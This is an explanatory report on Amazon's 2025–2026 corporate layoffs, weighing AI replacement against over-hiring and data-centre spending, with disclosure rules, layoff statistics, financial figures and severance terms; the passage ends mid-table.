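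The layoffs may have contributed to the problems too. Several engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their teams dealing with more "Sev2" incidents each day, which are faults that need a quick response to prevent an outage. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. The engineers' explanation is plausible, since agents produce more code to review and layoffs remove people who know how the older systems work. Testing it would require comparing incident counts before and after the cuts, adjusted for how many changes each team was making.

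## Has AI replaced the people who were laid off?

AI had probably not taken over the work of most of the roughly 30,000 people Amazon cut in October 2025 and January 2026. Few of its teams had reorganised their work around AI agents when it planned those cuts. Amazon was more likely correcting earlier over-hiring, perhaps expecting AI to soon let smaller teams do the same work. The case for direct replacement is somewhat stronger for the small rounds of late 2026, but it rests on timing and the kinds of jobs lost rather than a documented example.

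### What each explanation would look like

People who say that AI caused the layoffs can mean that AI already does the work of the people laid off, or that Amazon cut their jobs because it expects AI to do that work soon. Others think AI had little to do with the layoffs, and that Amazon made them because it had too many employees and too many managers.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What is known about Amazon |
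|---|---|---|
| AI already does the work | A named system handling a named task before the cut, and no extra work for those who stay | AI is in use in several affected areas, but with no clear link to the jobs cut |
| Amazon expects AI to do the work soon | Forecasts and targets that come before measured savings, and overloaded staff in the meantime | Jassy's forecast of June 2025, targets for AI use and some complaints of overload |
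| Amazon hired too many people and managers | Cuts in teams that grew fast, many of them managers, with the largest rounds first | Rapid growth until 2022, then large rounds followed by small ones |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same layoff. For example, a department may have to cut 10% of its staff because it hired too many people during the pandemic, and its head may choose to cut the jobs that AI seems most likely to take over.

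AI can also reduce the number of jobs without taking over any one person's job. Suppose ten engineers each spend 40% of their time writing code, and an AI tool makes that part three times faster. The team could then do its old workload in about 73% of the time, so eight people would be enough. Or all ten could stay and produce about 36% more. Whether Amazon cuts the two jobs depends on how much more software it wants, and the two people who leave may not be the ones who wrote the most code.

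### Amazon's stated reasons since June 2025

In a June 2025 memo, Jassy predicted that AI would shrink Amazon's corporate workforce over the next few years. Fortune (2025) reported on 1 July that, according to Jassy, AI agents were already handling coding, analytics and research at the company, but he didn't say that anyone had lost a job because AI was doing these tasks. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Andy Jassy says Amazon has chosen to ‘embrace’ AI*, noted that his tone had become more reassuring by the end of July, when he promised on an earnings call that AI would make employees' jobs "more enjoyable".

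In her message about the job cuts on 28 October 2025, Galetti argued that AI was speeding up business and that Amazon had to be leaner to keep up. The trade press took AI to be the reason for the cuts, as in CRN's headline *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says ‘AI’ Innovation Reason For ‘Reducing Roles’*. The message also gave readers some reason to suspect that AI was replacing workers. Galetti wrote that in 2026 the company would look for further places to "realize efficiency gains", and referred to what Jassy had said earlier in the year. In June, Jassy had used the words "efficiency gains" for what Amazon would get out of AI.

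Two days later, Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, asked Jassy whether AI was making Amazon efficient enough to keep its headcount roughly flat. Jassy replied that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least" and that the reason was culture, according to Amazon's (2025) transcript of the call. He said that a company that grows as fast as Amazon did ends up with many more people and layers, which can slow it down. He didn't say whether headcount would stay flat.

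Fortune's *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs* (2025) set this answer beside the June memo and Galetti's message, and it does seem to conflict with them. But after denying that AI was behind the cuts, Jassy added that the "technology transformation happening right now" made it especially important to be lean, flat and fast. He seems to have been denying only that AI was already doing the work of the people who left, which makes the conflict smaller.

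| Date | Speaker | Reason given for the cuts | What the speaker said about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2025 | Jassy | No cuts announced | It will reduce the corporate workforce over the next few years |
| 28 October 2025 | Galetti | Fewer layers, more money for the biggest bets | It lets companies innovate faster, so Amazon must be leaner |
| 30 October 2025 | Jassy | Culture, after years of fast growth | It was not driving the cuts "right now" |
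| 28 January 2026 | Galetti | Teams finishing the changes begun in October | Nothing |
| 22 July 2026 | Spokesperson, on the AGI group | A sharper focus on what matters to customers | Large AI models remain a priority |
| October 2026 | Spokespeople | Structure, priorities and the product roadmap | Nothing in the quoted statements |
| 1 and 2 December 2026 | Spokespeople | Structure, priorities and speed | Nothing in the quoted statements |

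The January cuts completed the layoffs begun in October, so they presumably had the same causes, even though Galetti did not mention AI in her January message. She came closest to the October argument when she wrote that the world was "changing faster than ever".

Amazon's explanations from later in 2026 fit almost any cause. In December, Glasser told KIRO 7 that Amazon was always looking at its team structures to make sure it could "move fast as we innovate for customers". A team may need a new structure because it has too many managers, because it has finished a product, or because AI now does part of its work. EconoTimes pointed out that Amazon had not said AI directly caused the December cuts, but the quoted statements don't rule it out either. Jassy's denial is more than a year old and concerned only the October 2025 round.

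Amazon's statements are therefore consistent with each other, but only because several are so vague. Eighteen months after the June forecast, none of the explanations in the table attributes a layoff to AI taking over work. The predicted reductions may not have begun, or they may be happening through vacancies that Amazon leaves unfilled, which it would not need to announce, or within the small rounds that it attributes to its organizational structure.

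This is harder to reconcile with Amazon's marketing, because AWS tells customers that some of Amazon's own teams now deliver software several times faster with AI. If that is right, Amazon must be using the extra capacity to build more, or it needs fewer engineers than before. Both may well be true, in different teams.

### Were Amazon's AI tools ready in time?

The dates are the best evidence that AI didn't directly replace the people laid off in the two large rounds. Amazon released Kiro, its main coding agent, in July 2025, and by late October the company was reportedly aiming to cut as many as 30,000 jobs. Three months is very little time to introduce a tool, measure what it saves and work out which jobs it makes unnecessary. In the summer of 2026 Amazon was still trying to extend its new AI working practices to another 2,000 teams, so many of the engineers laid off in January probably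 came from teams that hadn't adopted those practices.

The size of the cuts, however, doesn't rule out AI as a cause. Thirty thousand jobs are about 8.6% of a corporate workforce of 350,000. To do the same work, the remaining employees would need to be about 9.4% more productive on average. Liguori, the AWS engineer, felt 10% to 20% more productive even with the older coding assistants. That is one programmer's impression, and recruiters, lawyers and sales staff may have gained less. Still, an executive who believed in gains of that size could have planned to cut 30,000 jobs without expecting AI to take over anyone's whole job.

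By October 2026 the tools were much better, and engineers had spent more than a year learning them. The devices round of 28 October mostly affected software developers, whose work is what Amazon's agents do best. If AI directly replaced people in any round, it is more likely to have done so in this one than in January's. But the end of a product cycle could explain the October cuts equally well.

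### Evidence from the jobs that disappeared

Software engineers top Washington state's layoff lists, which is consistent with explanations involving AI but could simply reflect how many of them Amazon employs. The lists also include tax specialists, research scientists and directors, whose jobs have little in common beyond being at Amazon at the end of a long period of growth. Cuts across such different jobs fit a general reduction better than the replacement of particular tasks.

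Amazon's layoffs included some of the people in its AGI group who build large AI models, which makes it harder to argue that all the cuts benefited AI. *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (Millward, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who confirmed these layoffs and called building such models "one of the most important things we're working on". Nothing in the statement suggests that AI had taken over the laid-off employees' work.

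Replacement is more plausible in customer service, where teams lost jobs in October 2026, after Amazon had rebuilt its chatbot with generative AI. But Amazon already had a chatbot, so the effect on jobs depends on how many more problems the new one solves without a person. Jassy said only that customers had a better experience. The layoffs also affected corporate employees, many of whom probably design and manage customer service rather than answer customers. A better chatbot would first reduce the need for people who answer questions, and later the need for their managers.

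In seller support, too, merchants were already using Amazon's AI tools to write product pages or get advice when Selling Partner Services lost staff in May and October 2026. Writing a product page is mostly the merchant's job, so a tool that does it saves the merchant's time rather than Amazon's. But a merchant who gets good advice from AI may not need to contact an Amazon account manager. To show that this led to the layoffs, Amazon would have to compare how many requests its staff handled before and after it introduced the tool.

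Amazon cut human resources jobs in December 2026, and AI can do some of that work too. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, described a large company whose AI system answers employees' questions from the staff handbook and their benefits records. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), that company's human resources staff used the time they saved for longer conversations with employees about their careers. Amazon could have done the same, or decided it needed fewer staff.

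UPS, the delivery company, gave a more specific account of its own layoffs in early 2024. Its chief executive, Carol Tomé, said that new technologies including AI had helped make possible the largest job cuts in the company's history. As an example, she said that machine learning let salespeople prepare proposals without asking pricing experts for guidance (Fortune, 2024). She identified both the task and the people who used to do it, while Jassy's remarks about coding, analytics and research are much broader.

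Some published lists nevertheless include Amazon among the companies that have already replaced workers. Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* includes it because of Jassy's June memo, which is a forecast. Senator Sanders's office's *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025) combines the same forecast with the 27,000 jobs Amazon had cut since 2022, most of them before it had useful AI tools. Oracle, another cloud company on Tech.co's list, is a better example because it stated in its annual report that using AI across its operations had "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce".

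### Evidence from the people who stayed and the people Amazon hired

If AI had taken over the work of the people who left, the remaining staff should not have had to do it. Engineers reported more urgent faults after the layoffs, and employees complained in the open letter about demands for more output. Both accounts fit a company that cut jobs before AI could do the work, or one that cut too many jobs for other reasons. But they come from employees with grievances, and Amazon disputes the link between the layoffs and outages.

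Job advertisements offer another test. If Amazon soon advertised the same jobs again in the same teams, AI hadn't taken over that work. If no such advertisements appeared, AI might have taken it over, but Amazon might also have abandoned a project or decided that it never needed the job. Job titles alone would be a poor guide, because a software engineer in devices and one in cloud computing can do unrelated work.

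Amazon was still recruiting beginners. *They come in with an energy and excitement* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that the company would take on 11,000 interns and junior staff that year. AWS chief executive Matt Garman valued their fresh perspective. A company whose AI had already made junior office work unnecessary would be unlikely to hire so many. But the figure includes interns, most of whom presumably leave after a few months, and it would need to be compared with earlier years. Junior staff also cost less than experienced ones, so Amazon could be using AI to get more out of a cheaper team.

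### How strong is the case for over-hiring?

Over-hiring explains more of the record than AI does, and with fewer assumptions. The corporate workforce had tripled by 2022, and Jassy blamed fast growth for extra layers of management in September 2024, before he connected AI with job cuts. Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) argued that companies across the technology industry still had a "hiring hangover" from the period after the pandemic, and that AI was a lesser cause.

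The main difficulty with overstaffing as an explanation is the delay. Amazon had already cut about 27,000 corporate jobs by early 2023, and if it still had 30,000 too many, it is unclear why it waited more than two years to remove them. It may have tried gentler methods first, such as merging teams, or its idea of the right size may have changed. A workforce that seemed reasonable in 2023 could seem too large in 2025 to executives who had come to expect a great deal from AI. Jassy's forecast, four months before the cuts, makes the second explanation plausible, but proving it would require something like an internal staffing plan with a line for expected AI savings.

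### New York's automation checkbox

New York is one of the few places where Amazon has had to address this question on an official form. In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul announced that New York would be the first state to use layoff notices to collect information about AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned at the time that employers might be reluctant to admit that AI had played a role. Since March 2025, the online form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that check it must name the technology.

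More than 160 companies had filed notices in New York by February 2026, and none had marked the box. HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026) named Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among them. All three had discussed adopting AI.

Amazon's blank box establishes that it did not officially report automation as a cause of its New York layoffs. It is weak evidence that automation played no part. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, explained several ways in which an employer could leave the box blank even if AI mattered:

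- The state changed the form but not the law behind it, so employers may not know whether they have to answer.
- The form doesn't define "technological innovation or automation" clearly, and a company may decide that its use of AI doesn't count.
- Employers may think the box is only for layoffs in which AI was the sole cause.

Whether Amazon should have marked the box on its New York notice depends on what counts as a layoff caused by AI. If AI only has to be a contributing cause, Galetti's October argument means Amazon should have marked it. If a machine must have taken over the work, the blank box is consistent with Jassy's statement that AI was not driving the cuts. The notice covers only New York jobs.

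Other companies also left the box blank. If one company in 50 were inclined to mark it, and each decided independently, there would be about a 4% chance that none of 160 companies did. Hardly any employers seem willing to mark the box, so Amazon's blank does little to distinguish it from companies where AI played a larger part. A mark would have been far more informative. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb says "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether companies must answer.

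Two other state laws may produce better answers. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to say in their layoff notices whether the cuts are connected with AI or another technological change, according to Giella. California's governor signed a law on 30 September that will require extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. The state will publish quarterly summaries once the law takes effect in July 2027. The law does not change the existing thresholds or penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, so small or scattered cuts will still not be covered. Amazon filed notices in California after its October 2025 layoffs, and similar cuts there from July 2027 would come under the new rules.

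New York's legislature tried to go further in June 2026, passing a bill that may require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The bill's sponsors were still asking Hochul to sign it in August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

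A second New York proposal would do more to show whether AI had replaced workers in a case like Amazon's. It would apply when AI or other automation causes job losses "in whole or in substantial part", so automation would not have to be the only cause. Employers would have to describe the tasks they were automating and name the system's supplier, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations, the National Law Review reported. An employer could still leave out cuts based on a general belief that AI would help, but it would be much harder to leave out cuts made because a chatbot had taken over a department's work.

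### Counting the layoffs that employers blame on AI

Employers are much more willing to mention AI in announcements than on New York's form. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the totals for all causes, and Giella gives the number of cuts that employers attributed to AI.

| Period | Cuts blamed on AI | All announced cuts | Share blamed on AI |
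|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
| January to July 2026 | 112,713 | 477,033 | 24% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |
| November 2026 alone | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

The number of job cuts blamed on AI rose by 160% in a year. AI's share of all job cuts rose even faster, partly because other layoffs fell. Government job cuts, which had been very large in 2025, dropped by 92% and account for more than half of the overall decline. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have reached only about 12%.

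The monthly figures are erratic. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same data, put the November figure at more than 16 times October's. AI's ability to replace people could hardly have grown that much in a month. The count depends on a few large announcements and on how companies word them.

It also combines jobs that AI has already taken over with jobs that companies expect AI to take over. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Andy Challenger said the companies citing AI in November, which included insurers and makers of consumer products, were tying it to long-term plans. Such plans are weaker evidence of what AI can do today than layoffs at companies where software already does the work.

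Challenger's 2025 count of job cuts attributed to AI depends heavily on how its researchers interpreted Amazon's statements. Amazon's 14,000 cuts of October 2025 would make up about a quarter of that count if the researchers took Galetti's remarks about AI as a reason, and none of it if they went by Jassy's denial two days later. The 16,000 cuts of January 2026 don't belong in the 2026 count, because Challenger records stated reasons and Galetti's message gave none involving AI.

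### Surveys and labour market data

Data that don't depend on layoff announcements show a smaller effect so far. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked businesses in and around New York City about AI in August 2025. Many more were using it than a year earlier, but very few had laid anyone off because of it. They were more likely to retrain their staff. Some were hiring fewer people because of AI, while others were looking for people who knew how to use it. Businesses expected AI to lead to more layoffs and less hiring, especially in jobs for college graduates.

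The survey is useful because businesses were describing their own decisions to researchers, whom they had less reason to impress than investors or employees. However, it covers only one region and predates the large Amazon layoffs and the more capable agents of 2026. A survey that counts each business equally can also miss what happens to workers, because a company that cuts 14,000 jobs would be only one answer among many.

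Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data company Lightcast, came to a similar conclusion more than a year later. She told Human Resources Director in October 2026 that Lightcast was not seeing mass replacement of workers "in the labor data". CFi.CN likewise reported that several studies had found no large-scale unemployment from AI, but also reported that layoffs were relatively common at large companies that had adopted AI and that people early in their careers were more affected.

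Those findings are compatible, because AI may have little effect on total employment and still eliminate jobs at a few large companies. Amazon is where one would expect such losses, because it is large, it adopted AI early, and much of its office work is programming. But the link between adopting AI and laying people off doesn't show that one causes the other, since a company that wants to save money may do both.

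The New York Fed's results also suggest that layoffs are only part of AI's effect on jobs. If companies respond to AI mostly by hiring less, the people who lose out are applicants who never get an offer, and they won't appear in layoff notices. The number of corporate jobs Amazon fills each year might therefore be a better indicator of AI's effect than the number it cuts.

### Do companies exaggerate AI's role or hide it?

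Critics accuse companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs, or blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Executives and investors are generally optimistic that AI will raise profits, so blaming AI can make a company sound modern rather than careless for having hired too many people. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, posting online as random walker, argued that the belief that AI is replacing software engineers seems to rest on AI-washing, and cited New York's notices as part of his evidence. What employers announce does differ from what they report to the state, but the notices are weaker evidence than they seem because it is unclear whether employers have to mark the box.

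Other critics suspect that companies instead play down AI's role in layoffs. Companies have an obvious reason to do this, since admitting that software has replaced people can alarm employees and draw attention from politicians. Fortune described companies in 2024 as doing an "AI two-step", showing investors how much AI can do without directly linking it to job losses. After Tomé's remarks about pricing experts, a UPS spokesperson said that AI was not replacing workers.

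Amazon's behaviour in October 2025 resembles that pattern. Galetti featured AI prominently in her message, and Jassy played it down within two days. Neither accusation fits the company perfectly. If Amazon had wanted to blame AI for ordinary cuts, its chief executive would hardly have denied the connection to investors. Nor would the company have published a forecast, four months earlier, that AI would shrink its workforce if it were determined to hide AI's role.

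Jassy's denial to investors also deserves some weight because Amazon sells AI tools to other companies, and announcing that they had replaced 14,000 of its own staff would have been a powerful, if unpleasant, advertisement. But he was also speaking to employees whom Amazon was urging to use the same tools every day, and who would have had less reason to cooperate if they thought they were training their replacements.

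## Is Amazon cutting jobs to pay for data centres?

The wages Amazon saves by cutting jobs are far too small to pay for its data centres. It plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, and its cuts of roughly 17,250 corporate jobs by late October would save about 2% of that in a year. The spending may still have encouraged the cuts indirectly, because data centres add to Amazon's costs for years after it builds them, and payroll is one of the few large costs executives can reduce quickly.

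### How the spending plan grew

Capital spending is money spent on assets that last for years, such as buildings, computer chips and power equipment. Amazon's capital spending was $128 billion in 2025, and the company raised its plan for 2026 from $200 billion in February to $220 billion in July, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Most of the money goes to AI data centres, and some goes to robots and satellites. Jassy told investors in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 6,000 a day.

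Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy attributed the $20 billion increase in July to the higher cost of memory, so not all of the extra money bought additional capacity. He also said Amazon would still not have enough capacity to meet demand.

Quarterly spending has also risen during the year. It was $43.2 billion in the first quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and $75.9 billion in the third, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the October earnings call. Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

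### Record profits and a shortage of cash

Amazon is highly profitable. Amazon (2026) reported that in the third quarter of 2026, sales rose 12% to $201.9 billion and operating income, the profit from running the business, rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion. The latest figure was 13.9% of sales, the company's highest operating margin ever.

Amazon told investors that a $2.5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission and an estimated $1.8 billion in severance costs had reduced its operating income in the third quarter of 2025. Without those charges, operating income would have grown by about 30% from that quarter, instead of just over 60%.

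Amazon's cash position is much weaker. Its free cash flow, which is the cash from its operations minus what it spends on property and equipment, fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025. It had fallen to almost nothing in the first-quarter results (Amazon, 2026) and was negative in the second quarter. In the twelve months to the end of September, operations brought in $168.3 billion, but Amazon spent about $210.7 billion on property and equipment.

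| Twelve months to the end of | Free cash flow | Corporate cuts announced in the next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $14.8 billion | About 14,000 |
| December 2025 | $11.2 billion | About 16,000, plus a small round |
| March 2026 | $1.2 billion | Small rounds only |
| June 2026 | −$7.6 billion | Small rounds only |
| September 2026 | −$42.4 billion | Fewer than 2,250 by 5 December |

Amazon made its two largest cuts while its free cash flow was still positive. If it were cutting jobs because it was running out of cash, one would expect the cuts to grow as the cash disappeared. But in October 2025 executives presumably had a good idea of how much they would spend in 2026, so the cuts could have been an early response to a shortage they saw coming.

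Amazon has covered most of the gap by borrowing. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) raised $53.4 billion in long-term debt, compared with $0.7 billion a year earlier. Several large bond sales followed:

- In June it raised C$14 billion, about US$10 billion, in the largest Canadian dollar bond sale ever, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale*.
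- In July it sought at least $25 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn*.
- In September it raised £4.25 billion, about $5.8 billion, in its first sterling bond sale, according to Sunil (2026), in *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale*.
- On 1 December, the day of its most recent layoffs, it priced $13 billion of convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares under certain conditions.

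These amounts total about $107 billion, although not all of it is for data centres. Amazon listed debt repayment as well as AI infrastructure among the uses of the money it raised in December, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Announces $13 Billion Convertible-Bond Sale for Debt, AI Infrastructure* (2026). That sale alone raised more than twice what Amazon would save in a year by cutting 17,250 jobs.

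### Why wages reduce profit sooner than servers do

A company can report record profits while it runs short of cash because accounting rules treat wages and equipment differently. Suppose that in one year Amazon pays $1 billion in wages and buys $1 billion of servers that it expects to use for five years. It pays out $2 billion in cash. The wages reduce that year's profit by the full $1 billion, but the servers reduce profit by $200 million a year for five years. This yearly charge is called depreciation.

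Depreciation builds up when a company keeps buying equipment. If it bought $100 billion of these servers every year, the annual charge would be $20 billion in the first year, $40 billion in the second and $100 billion by the fifth, even though its spending stayed the same. Much of the cost of Amazon's 2026 building programme will therefore appear in its results in 2027 and later.

An executive who wants to protect this year's profit has a reason to consider cutting payroll first. Cancelling $1 billion of new servers would raise the year's profit by at most $200 million in this example, and the company would lose any sales the servers might have produced. Cutting $1 billion from the annual wage bill would eventually raise profit by $1 billion a year. The company would also still have to record depreciation on the servers it already owns, even if it decided it had bought too many.

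The annual expense also depends on how many years a company spreads the cost over. Amazon revised its estimate of how long its servers and networking equipment would last, which added $1.4 billion to its depreciation and amortisation in 2025, according to its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. If a corporate job costs $200,000 to $300,000 a year, that increase offset a year's savings from cutting roughly 4,700 to 7,000 jobs.

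### How much the job cuts save

Amazon does not publish an average, so the range of $200,000 to $300,000 is an assumption, meant to cover salary, benefits and shares. Morgan Stanley assumed $200,000 to $350,000 for each manager in its 2024 estimate, and other corporate employees probably cost somewhat less on average. Staff in India would cost less still, so the saving may be nearer the bottom of the range.

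On that assumption, cutting 17,250 jobs saves between $3.5 billion and $5.2 billion a year. Amazon's capital spending averages about $600 million a day, so a year of these savings would pay for six to nine days of it.

| Reduction in corporate staff | Annual saving | Share of 2026 capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| 17,250 jobs, cut by late October 2026 | $3.5–5.2 billion | About 2% |
| 30,000 jobs, October 2025 and January 2026 | $6–9 billion | About 3–4% |
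| All 350,000 corporate jobs of 2025 | $70–105 billion | About 32–48% |

Dismissing its entire corporate workforce would have saved Amazon less than half of what it is spending. To close the $42.4 billion gap in free cash flow through payroll alone, it would have had to cut about 141,000 to 212,000 corporate jobs. The July increase in the spending plan was several times larger than the annual saving from cutting 17,250 jobs.

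These figures don't subtract what Amazon has spent on hiring other people and raising pay elsewhere. The warehouse pay rise it announced in September costs more than $1.5 billion, about a third of the saving from cutting the 17,250 jobs. A company desperate for data-centre money would be less likely to raise pay, though Amazon also has to compete for warehouse workers before the holidays.

Layoffs cost money at first. In the quarter after the $1.8 billion severance charge, Amazon recorded another $2.4 billion for severance, legal and tax settlements, and assets that had lost value. Tax disputes accounted for $1.1 billion of this, so severance was at most $1.3 billion. Total severance over the two quarters was therefore between $1.8 billion and $3.1 billion.

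If all of that was for the 30,000 jobs, the savings would cover it within about two to six months of those employees leaving the payroll. Amazon's summary of its third-quarter 2026 results doesn't list a separate severance charge, which is unsurprising because the summer rounds seem to have involved few jobs.

### Why a small saving could still matter

Depreciation is a better comparison than capital spending for judging how the payroll saving affects profit, because the saving recurs every year and the purchases last for several. If the $220 billion of assets last eight years on average, they will add $27.5 billion a year to Amazon's costs once they are all in use. The payroll saving would offset between 13% and 19% of that. Eight years is only an illustration, since servers wear out much sooner than buildings, but the 2% figure clearly understates the saving's effect on profit.

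The payroll saving could also pay interest. At an assumed rate of 5%, the $107 billion Amazon raised in 2026 would cost about $5.4 billion a year, and the saving would cover about two-thirds to nearly all of that. The convertible bonds, which are part of that borrowing, pay only 0.75%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*, because investors can also exchange them for shares at about $341 each. Interest on these bonds will be about $98 million a year, roughly the cost of 325 to 490 corporate jobs.

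The effect on Amazon's margin is harder to measure. Without the two special charges, the operating margin would have been about 12% in the third quarter of 2025, so it rose by about 1.9 percentage points in a year. Cutting 30,000 jobs would save $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion a quarter, or 0.7% to 1.1% of sales. On its face, that could explain about half of the increase.

But AWS grew much faster than the rest of the company, and it earns about 39 cents of operating income on each dollar of sales, compared with about 7 cents elsewhere. Its share of Amazon's sales rose from about 18% to 23%, enough to raise the overall margin by about 1.3 points even if neither AWS nor the rest of the business had become more profitable. The job cuts probably helped, with rising depreciation hiding some of their effect, but the growth of AWS accounts for most of the record margin.

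That growth also makes the spending look less like a burden on the rest of the company. AWS's quarterly operating income was $6.4 billion higher than a year earlier, more than the 17,250 job cuts would save in a year. Some future income is already under contract. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026). Amazon has also invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, so it has helped finance one of its largest customers.

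### What executives and investors have said

Galetti's October 2025 remark about freeing resources for Amazon's "biggest bets" came closest to connecting the layoffs with the building programme. AI infrastructure is surely one of those bets, but "resources" could mean people and attention as well as money. Two days later, Jassy denied that the cuts were about saving money.

Jassy's denial is believable with regard to the total bill for data centres, because the layoffs save so little by comparison. It is less convincing with regard to margins, since executives who care about a company's culture can also want lower costs, and Amazon had just recorded the severance charge when he spoke. The strongest evidence in his favour is that he had already ordered managers to reduce layers in September 2024, and Amazon generated $38.2 billion of free cash flow that year.

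A year later, Jassy defended the spending without mentioning layoffs as a way to fund it. On the October 2026 call, he described AI as a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said that Amazon could afford the plan, 鲍 reported. He has also compared it with the early years of AWS. In a letter to shareholders, he recalled that AWS's rapid growth had required heavy capital spending and reduced free cash flow. At a planning meeting in 2014, a senior leader had asked, "Tell me again why we're doing this business?" AWS went on to become Amazon's most profitable division, but its success doesn't guarantee that a much larger investment will pay off.

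Investors were less confident. Amazon's shares fell by 5% to 7% in after-hours trading on 29 October, after it reported the $42.4 billion outflow. Herrera also pointed to weak advertising growth and a holiday profit forecast below analysts' expectations, so the fall was not a reaction to data centres alone. Amazon had cut jobs in Devices and Services the day before. If it hoped the cuts would reassure investors about costs, they had no noticeable effect.

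It would still be rational to hope that job cuts would raise the share price. The terms of the convertible bonds imply a price of about $262 on 1 December, which values Amazon at roughly $2.9 trillion. If the cuts persuaded investors that the company was worth 1% more, shareholders would gain about $29 billion, over five times the annual payroll saving. No executive has given this as a reason for the cuts, and the market's reaction in October gives little sign that they have this effect.

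Critics have focused on other consequences of the spending. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, warned that heavy borrowing by technology companies could make it more expensive for other businesses to raise money, and that a downturn among the largest companies could spread through the economy. The complaint about priorities in the employees' open letter would still apply even if none of the savings from the layoffs went to data centres.

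### Amazon compared with Microsoft and Oracle

Amazon is the largest spender among several companies with similar plans. According to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Alphabet expects to spend up to $205 billion in 2026, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Amazon all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

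Microsoft was the exception. Its operations generated almost $183 billion in cash in its latest financial year, about $15 billion more than Amazon's did in the twelve months to September, and it plans to spend $50 billion less than Amazon. Microsoft therefore has less need to find savings, so a shortage of cash would be a weaker explanation for layoffs there.

Oracle, by contrast, has linked its workforce reductions to its own use of AI. When a company both sells AI computing power and uses AI itself, it is hard to tell whether it cut jobs because of its own use of AI or to pay for data centres. Amazon does both, so the fact that its AI spending rose while its corporate jobs fell is weak evidence that the job cuts paid for the spending.

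## What happens to those laid off, and why is Amazon asking some of them back?

Most of the US employees Amazon laid off in January 2026 stayed on full pay for another 90 days while they looked for a different job inside the company. Those who then left received severance pay and help finding work elsewhere. Amazon hasn't disclosed how many found another job at the company. By September, its recruiters were emailing some former employees to invite them back for jobs in AI and cloud computing. The emails look more like ordinary recruiting for scarce skills than regret about the layoffs, though only a few are public.

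### Ninety days on the payroll

Amazon usually tells employees they are being laid off by email or text message early in the morning, as it did in Devices and Services in October 2026. In January, emails signed by Galetti began arriving on a Wednesday morning, according to Mediaweek's *Amazon axes 16,000 corporate roles worldwide* (2026). Galetti told recipients that Amazon was eliminating their roles after "a thorough review" and had restricted their badge access. Formal paperwork would follow through the company's document system.

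From then on the employees no longer had to work, but their pay and benefits continued for 90 days. Someone with a salary of $180,000 would earn about $44,000 in that time. Employees could use the 90 days to apply for other jobs at Amazon, and anyone who got one would stay with the company.

Amazon offered the others severance pay, health insurance where applicable, and outplacement, which is professional help finding a new employer. It also offered a year of free access to AWS Skill Builder, its online training service. GeekWire (2026) reported that employees could get severance even if they didn't look for another job at Amazon. Amazon has not published its formula for severance pay.

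The 90 days also serve as notice of the layoff. Where the federal notice requirement applied, Amazon had to give employees 60 of those days anyway. New York law requires 90 days, so Amazon may have chosen the longer period partly to have one rule for the whole country.

### Different terms by country and by round

The published terms have become less detailed since October 2025:

| Round | Time to find another job at Amazon | Other published terms |
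|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 90 days for most employees | Priority for internal candidates; severance, outplacement and health insurance |
| January 2026 | 90 days for most US employees | Severance, outplacement, health insurance and a year of online training |
| October 2026, retail jobs in Washington state | At least 90 days' notice | None in the state notice |
| December 2026 | Not published | Severance, outplacement and health insurance, varying by location |

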